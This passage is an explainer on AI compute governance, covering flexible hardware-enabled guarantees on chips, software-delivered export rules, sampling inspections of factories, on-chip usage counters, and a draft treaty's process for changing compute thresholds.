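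Some researchers want secure hardware with rules that can change. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), published on AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's website, proposes a compliance processor on each device. It requires that nobody can bypass the check without permanently disabling the device, and that decision-makers can change the rules "without retooling the hardware". CNAS similarly proposes that governments deliver new export rules to chips as software updates, and that a chip stop working if its operating licence expires.

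Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that technical thresholds are always imperfect and that countries should monitor and renegotiate them. Inspectors would also have to check that factories built the controls correctly. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of about one device in 1,000, using detailed imaging on some of them. If someone slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one.

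An update can only use what the chip can measure. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and traffic over NVLink and PCIe, although NVIDIA didn't design them to resist tampering. Secure versions of these counters would let a regulator move from a fixed cap to a ratio, or change the cap for a whole pod. But the regulator couldn't start counting traffic between two dies if that link had no counter. Designers who want the definition to stay open to change should therefore put counters on every link, including those that current rules don't cover.

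Someone also has to decide when to change the rules. Under the draft treaty, the head of its technical body could change the size of a covered group immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and either could veto the new definition.
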